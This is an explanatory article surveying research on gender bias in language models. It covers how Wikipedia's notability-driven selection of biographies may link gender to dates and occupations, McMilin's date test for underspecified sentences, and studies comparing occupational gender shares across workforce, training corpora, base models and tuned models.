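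Researchers have already carried out the main steps for other purposes. *Probing Across Time* (2021) describes versions of RoBERTa that were each trained on about 12 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia alone, news alone or stories alone. It compares their factual and commonsense knowledge, and reports that the type of text affected factual knowledge the most. Repeating the comparison with the masked gender task would show whether models learn a stronger link from Wikipedia than from news or stories, although it would not separate the effect of biographies from that of other articles.

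Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. Trhlik and colleagues cut a training run from more than 500 hours on a graphics processor to about 30 by using small BERT-like models that learn from about 100 million words. When they added gender-swapped copies of sentences to the training text, measured bias fell. It fell only slightly when they added the same number of unswapped duplicates, so most of the effect came from the change in gender balance. The small models responded to a range of bias-reduction methods much as BERT did. However, the bias tests did not involve dates, and a model trained on so little text may not learn much about particular years. Trhlik and colleagues recommend confirming promising results on larger models.

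Experiments on larger models take less compute if they repeat only part of the training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training text and saved copies from different stages of training. The researchers chose a short stretch of the training text, swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped occupations, and trained a saved copy on the edited version. The models then relied less on gender stereotypes when working out which person a pronoun referred to. An experimenter could edit biographies in the same way.

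The drawback is that a saved copy has already learned from everything before the edited stretch. In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The models became worse at recalling the facts they had just learned, but still scored at least 30 percentage points higher than if they had always given the most common answer. If editing one stretch of biographies left the link between gender and year in place, the model might have learned it from earlier biographies or from other documents. Training from scratch would avoid this uncertainty.

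Either design would need several runs of each version, because a single pair of models could differ by chance. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that gender bias goes up and down during training, and it provides scores for BERT from five runs with different random starting points. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated a run with the same starting point and the same text.

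A clear result would show that models learn the link from biographies, but not whether editors or their sources made the biographies unequal. Testing the notability rule itself would require training models on another version of the text, with added biographies of people who have no Wikipedia article even though other sources cover them well. If the link were weaker in those models, the editors' decisions would be part of the cause.

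## From BERT to GPT-3.5: sentences that leave gender open

A language model that has learned a false link between gender and dates should show it only when nothing else in the sentence determines the pronoun. McMilin (2024) hypothesizes that selection bias stays hidden in well-specified tasks, such as "In 1850, the girl lost ___ hat", but affects a model's output in underspecified ones, such as "In 1850, ___ was a child".

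The paper contrasts this with shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy clue although a better one is available. For example, a model might recognise cows by the grass around them. Grass is a decent clue, since cows often stand in fields, but the picture also shows the cow. A sentence that leaves gender open contains no better clue than the date, and McMilin calls relying on the date here a "method of last resort".

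### A toy model with a switch

McMilin demonstrates the idea with simulated numbers instead of text. In the five equations below, each N(0,1) is a separate random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and α is 10.

G = α × N(0,1)

W = (α / 2) × N(0,1)

S = 1 if W + G + N(0,1) > 2α, otherwise 0

X = W + γG + N(0,1)

Y = γX + G + N(0,1)

As before, G is gender, W is birth date or place, and S is selection. X is the text a model reads, and Y is the pronoun it has to predict. Treating gender or a sentence as a single number is unrealistic, but it makes every link easy to calculate.

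The first two equations draw G and W separately, so they are independent. The third keeps only the cases in which W and G, plus a little noise, add up to more than 20. McMilin says this keeps about 5% of cases, though an exact calculation gives 3.7%. Ignoring the noise, a case with a W of 2 is kept only if its G is above 18, while a case with a W of 12 needs a G above only 8. Among the cases kept, G therefore tends to be lower when W is higher, with a correlation of −0.69. If a high G meant "man" and a high W meant "born late", the link would run in the same direction as in modern biographies, where later-born people are less likely to be men.

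The last two equations contain the switch, γ. When γ is 0, the task is underspecified. The text (X) is then the date (W) plus noise, and the pronoun (Y) is gender (G) plus noise, so X and Y can be related only if W and G are. W and G are unrelated in the population, but selection links them, and this makes X and Y almost as strongly related (−0.66).

When γ is 1, the text also contains information about gender and helps to determine the pronoun. Selection links W and G exactly as strongly as before, but there is now also a real connection between X and Y, whose correlation is 0.97 in the population and 0.85 among the selected cases. The line that best predicts Y from X hardly changes: its slope is 1.79 before selection and 1.76 after. A model trained on the selected cases would therefore make nearly the right predictions for everyone.

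| Correlation between | In the population | Among selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| W and G, whatever the value of γ | 0 | −0.69 |
| X and Y when γ = 0 (underspecified) | 0 | −0.66 |
| X and Y when γ = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| X and Y when γ = 1 (well specified) | 0.97 | 0.85 |

McMilin uses only the values 0 and 1. The row for 0.5 follows from the same equations and shows that a partial clue gives much less protection, since the slope falls from 1.48 to 0.34. Many real sentences give only a partial clue. The word "engineer", for example, makes a man more likely but does not rule out a woman. The result for 1 also somewhat overstates the protection, because X is then almost the same sum that decides selection, and selection on the predictor alone does not change the predictions, as in the example of engineers and nurses.

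### The masked gender task on larger models

McMilin then ran the masked gender task, already tried on BERT and RoBERTa, on a wider range of models. The new version had 60 sentences for each of 30 years and 60 for each of 20 countries, or 3,000 in all.

One of the added models was GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next word. Two others were versions of its successor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained one on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It had also trained the other with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. McMilin also tested Facebook's BART and Google's UL2 and Flan-UL2. BART and UL2 had been trained on a mixture of tasks, such as filling gaps of various lengths, and Flan-UL2 is UL2 tuned to follow instructions.

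GPT models cannot directly fill a gap in the middle of a sentence, so McMilin placed each sentence inside a short prompt. One prompt instructed the model to read a passage carefully and fill in the gendered pronoun. Another was an unfinished statement that began "The gendered pronoun missing in this sentence". To avoid choosing prompts that suited the hypothesis, McMilin looked only for wordings that gave pronouns a high probability on a few trial dates, and stopped after finding these two. McMilin later added a third prompt, which reordered the words of the second, to check the effect of word order. All three call for a *gendered* pronoun, so they measure which gender a model favors when it has to guess, but not how often it would guess if the prompt didn't require it to.

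The GPT models generally showed links between gender and year or country similar to those in BERT and RoBERTa. The prompts can't fully explain these links, because BERT and RoBERTa had none. The fitted lines tended to be steeper for countries than for years, but the points for countries lay further from their lines.

Model size made little difference, even though GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smaller version of BERT. Post-training seemed to matter more, and McMilin suggests this may be because post-training uses relatively little data. But comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because OpenAI built GPT-3.5 on a newer base model that was also trained on computer code.

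BART and the UL2 models had the flattest lines. McMilin speculates that their varied training tasks gave them fewer underspecified predictions to make, so they were less likely to learn clues of last resort. The models also differ in design and amount of training text, and McMilin calls for further investigation.

McMilin raises a simpler possible reason in an appendix. These models gave gendered pronouns a low total probability, and the graphs show raw probabilities. For example, "she" might rise from 20% to 40% of the probability given to gendered pronouns. The line would then climb by 18 percentage points in a model that gives those pronouns 90% of the total probability, but by only 2 points in a model that gives them 10%. A strong link may therefore appear as a flat line.

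McMilin takes the fact that so many models show the link as support for the selection hypothesis. This support is limited because the models learned from large collections of English text that probably overlap. If that text links dates to pronouns for any reason, all the models could have learned the link from it.

### Using dates to detect an underspecified sentence

If a date changes the pronoun only when a sentence leaves gender open, researchers can use dates to find such sentences. McMilin chose to detect the problem this way rather than correct it because selected text alone does not contain enough information for a correction.

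The test sentences came from Winogender, a set of 120 handwritten templates from 2018, two for each of 60 occupations. Each template mentions a professional, such as a doctor, and another person, such as a patient. A pronoun then refers to one of them. The original templates leave gender open. McMilin added versions that call the other person "the man" or "the woman", bringing the total to 480 sentences. Only 120 of these determine the pronoun's gender, because in the rest the pronoun refers to the professional or to a person of unstated gender.

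Each sentence goes through the model twice, once with an early date in front ("In 1901") and once with a late one ("In 2016"). The score is the difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities of a female pronoun in the two versions. If "she" has a probability of 30% with the early date and 44% with the late one, the score is 14. McMilin classed a sentence as underspecified if it scored above 0.5, a convenient threshold that McMilin did not try to improve.

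In one doctor template, "The doctor told the man that ___ would be on vacation next week", the blank refers to the doctor. In the other, it refers to the patient, who would be at risk without a vaccination.

| Blank refers to | Word for the patient | BERT base | BERT large | RoBERTa base | RoBERTa large | GPT-3.5 SFT | GPT-3.5 RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | the man | 1.7 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
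| Doctor | the woman | 4.3 | 27.3 | 4.0 | 18.8 | 19.0 | 16.6 |
| Doctor | someone | 10.6 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 20.2 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Doctor | the patient | 1.9 | 6.6 | 14.7 | 16.6 | 11.2 | 3.3 |
| Patient | the man | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Patient | the woman | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Patient | someone | 11.3 | 10.5 | 41.3 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| Patient | the patient | 6.1 | 12.3 | 19.2 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 26.7 |

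Gender is specified only where the blank refers to a patient called "the man" or "the woman", and the scores there are close to zero. The threshold classifies 46 of the 48 scores correctly. One of the two errors is RoBERTa base's score of 0.7 for the woman at risk, which is just above the threshold.

The other error was GPT-3.5 RLHF's score of 0.0 when the doctor told "the man" about the vacation, even though the sentence does not give the doctor's gender. In an earlier paper, McMilin had considered whether the word "man" might make a model's prediction falsely certain, whoever the pronoun referred to, and that may have happened here. A fixed association between doctors and men would also produce a score of zero, but the same model's pronoun predictions did vary with the date when the patient was "someone" (7.8) or "the patient" (3.3). Either way, a low score shows only that the date made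 no difference, which can also happen when a model's prediction is confident but wrong.

The doctor sentences also show how the date effect combines with occupational bias. RoBERTa large gave "she" a higher probability for the patient than for the doctor, and later dates raised the probability for both. McMilin calls the two effects "approximately independent". The claim comes from a graph for one model and one occupation, but it agrees with Google PAIR's finding that later years shifted BERT towards "she" by about the same amount in every occupation. If the effects are independent in general, researchers can compare two occupations fairly as long as both sentences have the same date.

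### How often the detection works

McMilin reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the score's accuracy on underspecified sentences and its accuracy on well-specified sentences. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because a rule that labeled every sentence underspecified would be right for 360 of the 480 sentences, or 75%, even though its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

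The paper includes a second, simplified test with 144 sentences. Each sentence is about only one person, so it is clear whom the pronoun refers to. For example, an engineer says that "he" or "she" needs more time, and some versions of the sentence also call the engineer "male" or "female". The table also includes three models that McMilin added in a later version of the paper.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, Winogender | Balanced accuracy, simplified |
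|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| BERT large | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| BART base | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| BART large | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| UL2 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 SFT | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5 RLHF | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 0.70 | 0.86 |

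On the Winogender sentences, the method worked best with RoBERTa large and GPT-3.5 SFT. For BART base and UL2, it did no better than guessing on the simplified test. McMilin expected poor results for models whose pronoun predictions depend little on dates, since the score relies on that dependence.

The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from GPT-3.5 SFT. On the simplified test, its score detected 92% of the underspecified sentences and wrongly flagged none of the others. RoBERTa large's results are harder to explain, because its balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 on Winogender to 0.57 on the simplified sentences, which should have been easier. Its score wrongly flagged 61% of the simplified sentences that state the person's gender, so the date changed the pronoun's probability by more than half a percentage point even after words such as "female engineer". A higher threshold might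 have excluded these small changes, but they do not fit the idea that dates matter only when a sentence leaves gender open. McMilin does not settle why some models do worse on the simplified test.

Even a perfect result would show when a learned link affects the output, but not that selection created the link. A link learned from war reports or old novels would also stop affecting the output once the words "the man" determined the pronoun.

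### GPT-4 and the models since

The published paper stops at GPT-3.5. OpenAI later made word probabilities available for its GPT-4 models, and McMilin tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo Preview on 17 February 2024.

With GPT-4, the score never wrongly flagged a well-specified sentence, but it detected only 24% of the underspecified Winogender sentences and 27% of the simplified ones. With GPT-4 Turbo Preview, it detected 47% and 75%, and the link between gender and year was also stronger than in GPT-4. The GPT-4 models predicted "they" more often than earlier models did, so McMilin included neutral pronouns in the score.

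McMilin suggests that newer models may have seen the well-known Winogender sentences during training, which could have weakened the date effect. Memorising the exact sentences can't fully explain GPT-4's result, because the model did almost as badly on the simplified sentences, which McMilin had reworded.

No published study appears to have repeated the date test on a model from 2025 or 2026, so GPT-4 Turbo Preview appears to be the newest model tested this way. McMilin's public code, *Reproducing Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, makes it fairly easy to run the test on models that report their most likely words. But OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-3 and the SFT and RLHF versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can rerun the test on them to check the original results.

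The most similar recent experiment changed the text around a sentence but did not use dates. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on sentences from *WinoPron* (2024), a revised version of Winogender. For example, a model had to choose "he" or "she" for a mechanic after reading another sentence that referred to the customer as "he" or "she". The customer's gender is not evidence of the mechanic's, but all five models tended to choose the same pronoun for both. GPT-3.5 RLHF may have made the same mistake with the doctor and "the man".

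Kumar and colleagues also tried adding unrelated sentences that contained no pronouns. These had a smaller effect in most of the models, but they still changed some answers. Any inserted text may therefore slightly shift a model's pronoun predictions. McMilin's score partly allows for this because it compares two dates in sentences with the same number of added words. But the score does not depend on the direction of the change, so a random shift of more than half a point also counts as a detection. A useful control would be to insert numbers that are not dates, such as "In room 1901" and "In room 2016", and see whether the predictions shift less.

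Newer models do not all lean towards men either. Without any added text, GPT-OSS 20B was close to even, Llama 3.1 8B slightly favoured female pronouns, and Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B favoured male ones. In stories by ten models, *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found women in at least 80% of the stories for 35 of 106 occupations, and men in at least 80% for only 5. McMilin's results for GPT-3.5 may therefore not carry over to current models, although a model that favours "she" overall could still link gender with dates.

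A date might also influence the pronoun without the model inferring anything about the person. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and measured how likely the next sentence was to begin with "She" or "He". In four base models, walking past a place or thing associated with one gender nearly doubled the odds of the matching pronoun on average. When the person used it, for example by shopping at the store, the odds rose by a factor of about 2.2. A year that often appears near "he" in the training text could raise the odds of "he" in the same way.

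This experiment also shows that McMilin's work is hard to repeat on models tuned to follow instructions. These models gave "She" and "He" almost no probability at that point, so Chen and colleagues could measure the pronoun odds only in base models and had to count written answers from the tuned ones. Such answers can depend heavily on the question. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared eight models' direct answers about who does various tasks with the characters in their stories. The stories shifted towards men for 15 of 22 tasks, most of all for cooking, which the models had associated with women when asked directly. This suggests that a new version of the country test should use more than one kind of question, although the study doesn't test for a false link between gender and country, because surveys find real differences in who does these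 tasks.

*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to compare a model's date effect with its training text. The study tested 28 models on sentences without words strongly associated with either gender. It counted a model as neutral on a sentence if the model gave neither the "he" nor the "she" version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. Models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences. For "We appreciate that ___'s here", 22 of the 28 preferred the male pronoun.

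These sentences do not vary the date, so they show a general preference and not a link with time. To choose them, Belem and colleagues calculated how strongly each word is associated with "she" rather than "he" in the Pile, a public collection of training text, by counting how often words appeared within ten words of each other. Researchers could do the same calculation for "1850", "1900" and "1950" and run the masked gender task on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. They could then compare the training text with the models' predictions, which has not yet been done for BERT. To find out how much of the link comes from biographies, they would have to count the words in Wikipedia's biographies separately from the rest of the Pile.

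## Gender and occupation: from training text to model output

Occupation is a harder case than birth year because it does carry information about gender. Most nurses are women and most carpenters are men, so a model that favours "she" in a sentence about a nurse may have learned a fact about the workforce. But it may have learned an exaggerated version of that fact from text that covers some people more than others, and its developers may have changed its predictions again during post-training, so the sentence alone may not show why the model favours "she".

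### Four shares to compare

Researchers could separate these causes by measuring women's share of each occupation in four places: the workforce, Wikipedia's biographies, the full training corpus and the model's output. They would need to measure the output both before and after post-training.

| Compare | With | Possible reasons for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | Wikipedia biographies | Notability, the sources it relies on, or a different mix of countries and periods |
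| Wikipedia biographies | Whole corpus | News, novels, forums and other text |
| Whole corpus | Base model's output | How the model learned from the text |
| Base model's output | Tuned model's output | Post-training |

In the invented example of engineers, women were 15% of the workforce but 8.1% of the engineers with biographies. If 8% of the engineers in a base model's output were women, the output would be closer to Wikipedia than to the workforce. But women might be just as underrepresented among engineers in news and novels, so the researchers would also have to measure women's share of engineers in the rest of the corpus.

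The four shares also have different units. Labour statistics count workers, and Wikipedia's figures count people with articles. Corpus studies usually count gendered words near an occupation's name, so a famous engineer who appears in 1,000 articles counts 1,000 times, and the "he" in a sentence about a nurse may refer to the patient. Studies of model output count fictional characters. A small gap between two of the shares may reflect only the difference in units.

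No published study appears to have measured all four shares for the same occupations. Studies usually leave out Wikipedia's biographies, although these are fairly easy to count. *Wikigender* (2022), for example, counted women and men in the 100 most common occupations, which covered 79% of the English Wikipedia's biographies.

### Studies that include Wikipedia

Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) come closest to the full comparison in *The Birth of Bias*. They trained a small language model only on English Wikipedia, using about 90 million words. For 54 occupations, they compared the text, the model and US labour statistics.

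They counted how often each occupation appeared within a 35-word stretch of text that also contained a male word such as "he" or a female word such as "she", then adjusted the counts for how common the words were in general. This adjustment removes any overall surplus of male words, so the result shows which occupations lean more towards men than others do, but not whether Wikipedia underrepresents women overall.

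The correlation between these text scores and the labour statistics was only 0.33, compared with about 0.4 for the gender associations inside the trained model. With 54 occupations, chance could easily explain the difference. The correlations could be weak because Wikipedia distorted the gender balance of occupations, or because there was too little data, since "receptionist" appeared only 66 times in the text. The counts also covered all kinds of articles, so they cannot be used to isolate the effect of biographies.

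Word counts can also mislead because writers mention gender more often for some occupations than for others. If people wrote "female carpenter" because women carpenters are unusual, but just "carpenter" for men, "female" would appear near "carpenter" more often than women's share of the job would suggest. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, looked for this pattern in Wikipedia and Reddit. The title refers to an earlier finding that people say "blue banana" but rarely "yellow banana".

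The researchers counted how often "male" or "female" directly described each of 37 occupations. Neither Reddit nor Wikipedia showed strong evidence that writers mention gender more often when it is unusual for the occupation. Reddit writers mentioned both genders more often for occupations with many women, with a correlation of about 0.5. The same pattern was very weak in Wikipedia, and weaker still in a version of Wikipedia that the researchers rewrote using Llama 2.

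These results remove one worry about word counts, at least for the words "male" and "female", but they do not show women's share of an occupation in Wikipedia. When a text did not state someone's gender, Ju and colleagues used US labour statistics to fill it in. This assumes that the people in the text have the same gender balance as the workforce, but selection would change that balance. Ju and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and mention Wikipedia's "fame bias".

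Wikipedia can also link gender to an occupation without describing any particular person. German has separate male and female words for most jobs, and *(Weitergeleitet von Journalistin)* (2017) compared the titles of German Wikipedia's articles about professions with the German labour market. For 799 of 859 professions, the female word redirected to an article under the male one. Nursing was among them, although about 85% of German nursing staff were women. The notability rule for people doesn't affect these titles, so a model trained on them could learn a male default regardless of who gets a biography.

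### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo

The most complete study of the other three shares, *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), does not examine Wikipedia separately. The researchers followed 220 occupations from US labour statistics to Dolma, a public corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and then to OLMo 7B, an early OLMo model trained on it. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation.

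Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. For most occupations, women's share in Dolma was below their share of the workforce. Even in healthcare support, a field usually associated with women, female and male words appeared almost equally often.

One would expect this if the people who get written about are disproportionately men. One would also expect it if male words are more common throughout the corpus, because a general surplus of "he" lowers women's apparent share of every occupation. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to work out whom each pronoun referred to.

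They then had three versions of OLMo 7B write more than three million texts about the same occupations. The base model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". In nearly every sector, women's share was lower in its texts than in the corpus. The drop was about 3 percentage points for office support jobs and 16 for farming, fishing and forestry. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplified the imbalance in its training text.

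Part of the drop may come from the counting method, which kept only texts whose gendered words were all male or all female. Suppose that every text mentions two people and that each has a 30% chance of being a woman. Then 9% of the texts mention two women and 49% mention two men. Women's share of the remaining texts is 16%, although the model made 30% of its characters women. The corpus figures come from counting words sentence by sentence, so they would not shrink in the same way.

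The two tuned versions produced the opposite result. One had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other, OLMo 7B Instruct, had gone through SFT and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train a model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In the Instruct model's texts, women's share exceeded their share in Dolma by 52 points for the life and social sciences and 51 for architecture and engineering, but by only 10 for construction and 7 for installation and repair.

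A common way of scoring bias would miss this reversal. Thaler and colleagues also calculated how far each occupation was from an even split between men and women. The average distance was 0.25 in both Dolma and the Instruct model's output, even though Dolma leaned towards men and the Instruct model mostly towards women.

The tuning data contain more male words than female ones. In the SFT data, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. That is still more balanced than Dolma, which may be why the fine-tuned model wrote about more women than the base model did. The DPO data are a better clue. The average imbalance towards male words was 12.8% among the preferred answers and 20.4% among the rejected ones. DPO trains a model on the difference between the two, so it could make the model write about women more often even though both sets had more male words.

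The researchers gave the base model unfinished sentences and the tuned models questions, so this difference may account for part of the reversal. However, the reversal is large, and rewording the prompts within each model had little effect on women's share.

### Post-training in OLMo 3

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) repeated part of this work on the 7-billion-parameter version of the newer OLMo 3. They compared the base model with copies saved after each of three tuning stages: SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

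The models wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, with or without a university education, from prompts that did not state the person's gender. They wrote 20 stories for each combination of profile, model and randomness setting, for a total of 9,600. Another language model then read each story and labelled the main character as male, female or unstated. When the researchers tested this method on stories whose prompts did state the gender, 90.5% of the labels were correct.

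| Stage | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise women's share of characters from 10% to 26%, or from 50% to 76%. The intervals overlap heavily, so the evidence that tuning raised women's share is much stronger than the evidence that every stage raised it further.

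Occupation affected the odds of a female character far more than tuning did. The odds were more than 1,000 times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter. The statistical model behind these figures assumes that each tuning stage multiplies the odds by the same amount for every occupation, so it cannot show whether the ranking of occupations changed. In the separate figures for each occupation, the most male-dominated ones remained the least likely to have female characters.

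Gadhia and colleagues then searched for the cause in the SFT data, about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses. Female words such as "she", "mother" and "queen" were only 7.7% more frequent than their male counterparts, while the odds of a female character had more than doubled. When the data mentioned one of the 15 occupations, the person was usually a man. Neither pattern can account for the increase in female characters.

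But the count covered the whole dataset, and most of a tuning dataset is not fiction. If the stories had mostly female main characters, the model could have learned to write about women when asked for a story, even though those stories would barely change the total. Counting main characters by gender in the stories alone would test this.

Before any post-training, the OLMo 3 base model gave women a larger share than US labour statistics do in nearly all of 84 candidate occupations. OLMo 7B had done the reverse. The two models were trained on different text and given different prompts. The OLMo 3 prompt introduced a personal narrative with any missing details filled in, and listed name, gender and ethnicity as examples. Mentioning gender and ethnicity might make a model more likely to choose a woman. Until someone tests both base models with the same prompts, it is unclear whether the difference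 came from the training text or the prompts.

### Stories and personas from commercial models

Audits of commercial models cannot trace a bias back through the training data, which developers keep private, but they cover the systems most people use. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* asked ten models only for the opening of a story and the main character's full name, then inferred gender from the name. The models made at least 80% of the characters women in 35 of 106 occupations. For every model, the average share of male characters was 14 to 29 percentage points below men's share of the US workforce.

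The study also compared the models' rankings of the occupations with rankings from US labour statistics for 2023 and from ratings, published in 2003, of how male or female each job seemed to people. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of occupations that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For GPT-4o mini, tau was 0.59 with the labour statistics and 0.67 with the ratings, so about 80% and 84% of pairs, respectively, were in the same order. All ten models matched the ratings better than the labour statistics.

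The study presents this as evidence that the models follow stereotypes rather than the real workforce. But the two sources are twenty years apart. People in 2003 may have described the workforce of their time fairly well, and models trained on decades of text may have learned from text of that period. Comparing the models with labour statistics from 2003 would help to distinguish stereotypes from outdated facts.

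The study ran the same test on GPT-2 XL, an older model without modern post-training, to see whether tuning had caused the surplus of women. Men were the main characters in 82% of its stories. This fits the results for OLMo 7B, but GPT-2 XL also differs from recent models in size and training text, so the comparison is weaker than one between two stages of the same model.

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked for structured profiles instead of stories. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium produced more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, each with a name, gender, salary and short biography. Women were somewhat overrepresented on average, but the averages hide how the models reached them. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every single profile the same gender.

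If such a model gives women a 55% probability for an occupation but always outputs the more likely gender, all of its profiles for that occupation will be of women. A base model that samples words according to their frequency in its training text would not do this. Post-training, however, rewards good answers to single requests, and each answer can be good even if a thousand of them together have the wrong proportions.

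In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, the majority gender in the model's output was the opposite of the majority in the real workforce. In 20 of those 27, the output had a majority of women. Women are 23% of American chefs, but most chefs in all four models' output were women. In Gemini's output, women were 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers, compared with 20% and 15% in the workforce. Truck drivers, construction workers and electricians remained overwhelmingly men.

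How strongly the models favour women depends on the method. Van der Linden and colleagues fitted one curve to the results of all four models, and it was 6.1 points below women's real share in an occupation of typical gender balance. The separate curves were 7 to 11 points above the real share for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek, and 7.6 points below it for Gemini, the model with the most reversals. Their method gives less weight to unusual occupations, which may be why Gemini's female engineers and developers had so little influence on its curve. The reversals are easier to interpret than the curves because each compares one occupation with its own labour statistic.

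### Why early bias and a late surplus of women can both be real

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to contradict the OLMo results. The study tested more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training, including OLMo 2 in three sizes, and found that bias forms early and that post-training changes it little. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the bias appeared within the first 7% of pre-training, at about the same time as basic language ability.

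They measured bias with pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other contradicting it. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. An unbiased model would score about 50%. The two test sets are StereoSet, with 2,106 pairs about gender, race, religion and professions, and CrowS-Pairs, with 1,677 pairs on a wider range of subjects.

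Yahia and colleagues counted how often the key words of each sentence appeared within 40 words of each other in samples of the training text. The model tended to show a stronger stereotyped preference on pairs whose stereotyped words appeared together more often, even after allowing for how common the words were. This relationship was absent in untrained models, appeared within the first few thousand training steps and remained after tuning. In a separate set of models that differed only in their training text, leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests.

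The smallest OLMo 2 model's gender score on CrowS-Pairs rose modestly early in training. An untrained copy chose the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the 320 gender pairs, and after 20,000 training steps the model did so in 63%. The score over the whole test rose more, from 46% to 58%.

To see whether tuning had altered the bias internally, the researchers scrambled the word for the person or group in a sentence, which disrupted the model's preference. They then restored parts of the model's internal activity one at a time to find which parts brought the preference back. Activity copied from the base model into the tuned one restored the preference about as well as the tuned model's own activity, and the same was true in the other direction. The preferences did change somewhat in strength. For sentences about professions, they grew 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7% stronger in Qwen2.5 but 8.9%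 weaker in Llama 3.2.

These results don't measure how many women a model writes about. In StereoSet, both sentences in a pair have the same subject, such as a scientist, and differ only in how they describe that subject. If tuning doubled the number of women scientists in a model's stories, its StereoSet score might not change. The results for professions also include stereotypes that have nothing to do with gender.

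Even a test that compared "he" with "she" could miss a general shift. Suppose that a base model makes 80% of secretaries and 5% of carpenters women, and that tuning multiplies the odds of a woman by 3.14 for both. The shares become 93% and 14%, which raises their average from 42.5% to 53%. But "she" is still the more likely pronoun for the secretary and "he" for the carpenter, so a score based on which pronoun is more likely would not change.

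The models and tasks were different too. Yahia and colleagues measured the probability of prewritten sentences in OLMo 2, whereas in the OLMo 3 study the model wrote new stories. A tuned model may have learned to make the hero of a story a woman while keeping its old associations between words. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, found such associations in four open models, three of them tuned. Placing a word such as "nurse" near a first name shifted the model's internal representation of the name in the female direction.

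### What this means for notability

The table shows how little of the evidence involves Wikipedia.

| Study | Workforce | Wikipedia | Corpus | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Wal and colleagues | US | Words in all articles | Same as Wikipedia | Yes | No |
| Ju and colleagues | US | "Male" and "female" before job titles | Reddit only | No | Rewritten Wikipedia only |
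| Thaler and colleagues | US | No | Dolma | Yes | Yes |
| Gadhia and colleagues | US | No | Tuning data only | Yes | Yes |
| *More Women, Same Stereotypes* | US | No | No | GPT-2 XL only | Yes |
| van der Linden and colleagues | US | No | No | No | Yes |
| Yahia and colleagues | No | No | Samples | Yes | Yes |

Wikipedia has too few women in most occupations, while many current models write about too many. The selection of biographies can still affect these models' output, as the example of the invented engineers shows. A model that learned from the whole workforce would start with women as 15% of engineers, and one that learned only from biographies would start with 8.1%. If tuning then multiplied the odds that an engineer is a woman by 3.14 in both models, the shares would become 36% and 22%. An audit would show too many women in both, since the true share is 15%, even though selection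 would have lowered the share by 14 points in the model trained on biographies.

The distortion would still be visible in the comparison between occupations, because multiplying all the odds by the same number leaves the ratios between them unchanged. The odds ratio between nurses and engineers would still be 51 in the model that learned from the workforce and 102 in the one that learned from biographies. The persistence of the ranking therefore matters more for the notability question than the total number of women does.

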